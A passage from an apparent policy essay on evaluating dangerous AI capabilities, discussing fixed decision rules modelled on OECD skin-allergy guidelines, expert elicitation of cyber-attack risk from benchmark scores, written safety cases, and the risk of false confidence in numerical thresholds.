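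A fixed rule can also stay in use when the tests in it are replaced. In a 2026 analysis, the OECD replaced individual skin tests with others that measure the same event, kept the rule for interpreting them, and reported how the new combinations performed. AI evaluators could do the same when models saturate one of their tests. They would have to check the accuracy again after each replacement. The OECD's general position is that a substitute should improve the performance of the whole set.

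### Asking experts for probabilities

A risk model breaks a harm into steps and assigns a number to each. Where there are no data, experts estimate the numbers, and evaluators can first show them an AI model's test scores. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot of this method using Cybench, a set of professional-level hacking exercises, and concludes that the method is promising but needs improvement.

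Suppose a group of experts learns that a model finishes AISI's range in 3 of 10 attempts, and then estimates what would happen if criminals could use the model against small companies. The numbers are invented.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 300 |
| Attacks per group each year | 10 | 20 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Successful attacks each year | 100 | 480 |

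The test score is mainly relevant to the third row, and even there the experts have to allow for defenders. Most of the increase comes from the first two rows, which depend on how many people want to attack and how cheap the model makes attacks, so a company that concentrated on test scores would miss most of it.

The total is very uncertain. If each of the three estimates in the last column could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the plausible range is about 145 to 1,600 attacks a year. If the experts share a bias that makes all three wrong in the same direction, the total could be anywhere from 60 to 3,840.

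To make this a prediction model, the experts could give their estimates for several scores in advance. They might say the chance of success is 5% for a model that never finishes the range, 8% for one that finishes 3 times in 10, and 15% for one that finishes 8 times in 10. An evaluator could then draw a curve through these estimates and use it to convert any new score into a probability. The curve would supply the algorithm, but its accuracy would still be unknown.

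Experts' estimates can be badly wrong, as the forecasts for Hong and colleagues' trial were. The forecasters overestimated how well both groups of novices would do, so a risk model built on their numbers would have had the wrong starting point, even if they were right about how much the AI models help.

Organisers can limit this problem by testing the experts. In a method developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, experts also answer questions to which the organisers know the answers, and those who do well get more weight in the final estimate. Unpublished results from laboratory trials or from attacks on consenting companies would be good subjects for these questions. Even experts who answered them all correctly might be no better than anyone else at estimating the chance of a catastrophe, which is a very different kind of question.

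The main advantage of a risk model is that reviewers can check each part separately. Police records give some idea of the number of criminal groups, and trials at consenting companies could test the chance of success. If the estimate is wrong, reviewers can find out which row caused the error.

### Written safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some countries require operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms to write them. An AI company could write one to argue that a model can't carry out serious cyber attacks. The company would list the kinds of attack that matter, choose tasks that any capable attacker would have to be able to do, show that the model fails them, and argue that its evaluators tried hard enough to get the model to succeed.

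Safety cases can include evidence that doesn't fit a formula, such as an unusual result in one transcript or a new attack technique. They also show which assumption a critic should attack. The reasons for trusting a prediction model are in its validation study, but for AI there is often no such study, so somebody has to write the reasons out.

An argument that depends on many claims can be weaker than it looks. If a safety case depends on five independent claims, and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%. Authors seldom assign probabilities to their claims, so readers may come away more confident than they should be.

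The people writing a safety case may also start by assuming the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that mattered. People widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and this undermined the work. An AI company that has released many models without a disaster could easily make the same assumption about the next one.

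A safety case works better alongside a fixed rule than in place of one. In the skin guideline, the OECD lets regulators consider an inconclusive prediction with all the other evidence, including clinical data and results for similar chemicals. AI companies could likewise apply their rule first and write a safety case when the result is inconclusive or when they want to depart from the rule.

### Would a numerical rule invite false confidence?

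People may trust a precise figure more than they should. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Because melanoma is rare, an app that always answered "no melanoma" could achieve similar accuracy.

The figure also depends on choices that are not purely technical. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four: which measures to use, how to balance them, what data to test on, and what level is acceptable. Plain accuracy, for instance, counts a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm. Similarly, choosing whether one positive test is enough or two out of three are needed means deciding how many harmless models it is worth holding back to catch a dangerous one. A company that presented its rule as pure measurement would be hiding that decision.

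A company that knows a fixed rule's cut-off can also manipulate the result by stopping its elicitation just short of the cut-off. Several undisclosed tests and an outside evaluator would make this harder.

These are good reasons to publish a rule's uncertainty and the value judgements in it, but not to prefer unstated judgement, which involves the same choices. A committee that weighs twenty tests in private has also decided how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and its members may disagree about the answer. Outsiders can't calculate how often the committee is wrong, because they don't know what it would have concluded from different scores. The counts for the skin rule are public, including the 19 allergens that it classified as harmless, so anyone can argue that 19 is too many.

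People can also improve a written rule. When the OECD's experts reviewed the points-based approach to skin allergy, they lowered the score needed to call a chemical a strong allergen from 7 to 6, because this identified strong allergens better. The OECD allows such changes if developers document them, justify them scientifically and describe their consequences. An AI company would describe the consequences by listing which of its earlier models the new rule would have classified differently.

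EU law already requires something similar of companies that sell AI systems for high-risk uses, such as some medical devices. They must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", list the accuracy measures they used and explain why those measures suit the system. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the technical standards being prepared will probably give little guidance on what level is acceptable, so companies will have to choose and defend one themselves. For dangerous capabilities, a company could publish a rule that covers inconclusive results and state plainly that the rule's miss rate is unknown. It could let its experts add safeguards beyond those in the rule whenever they are worried, but require written reasons and an outside reviewer before they remove any of the rule's safeguards.
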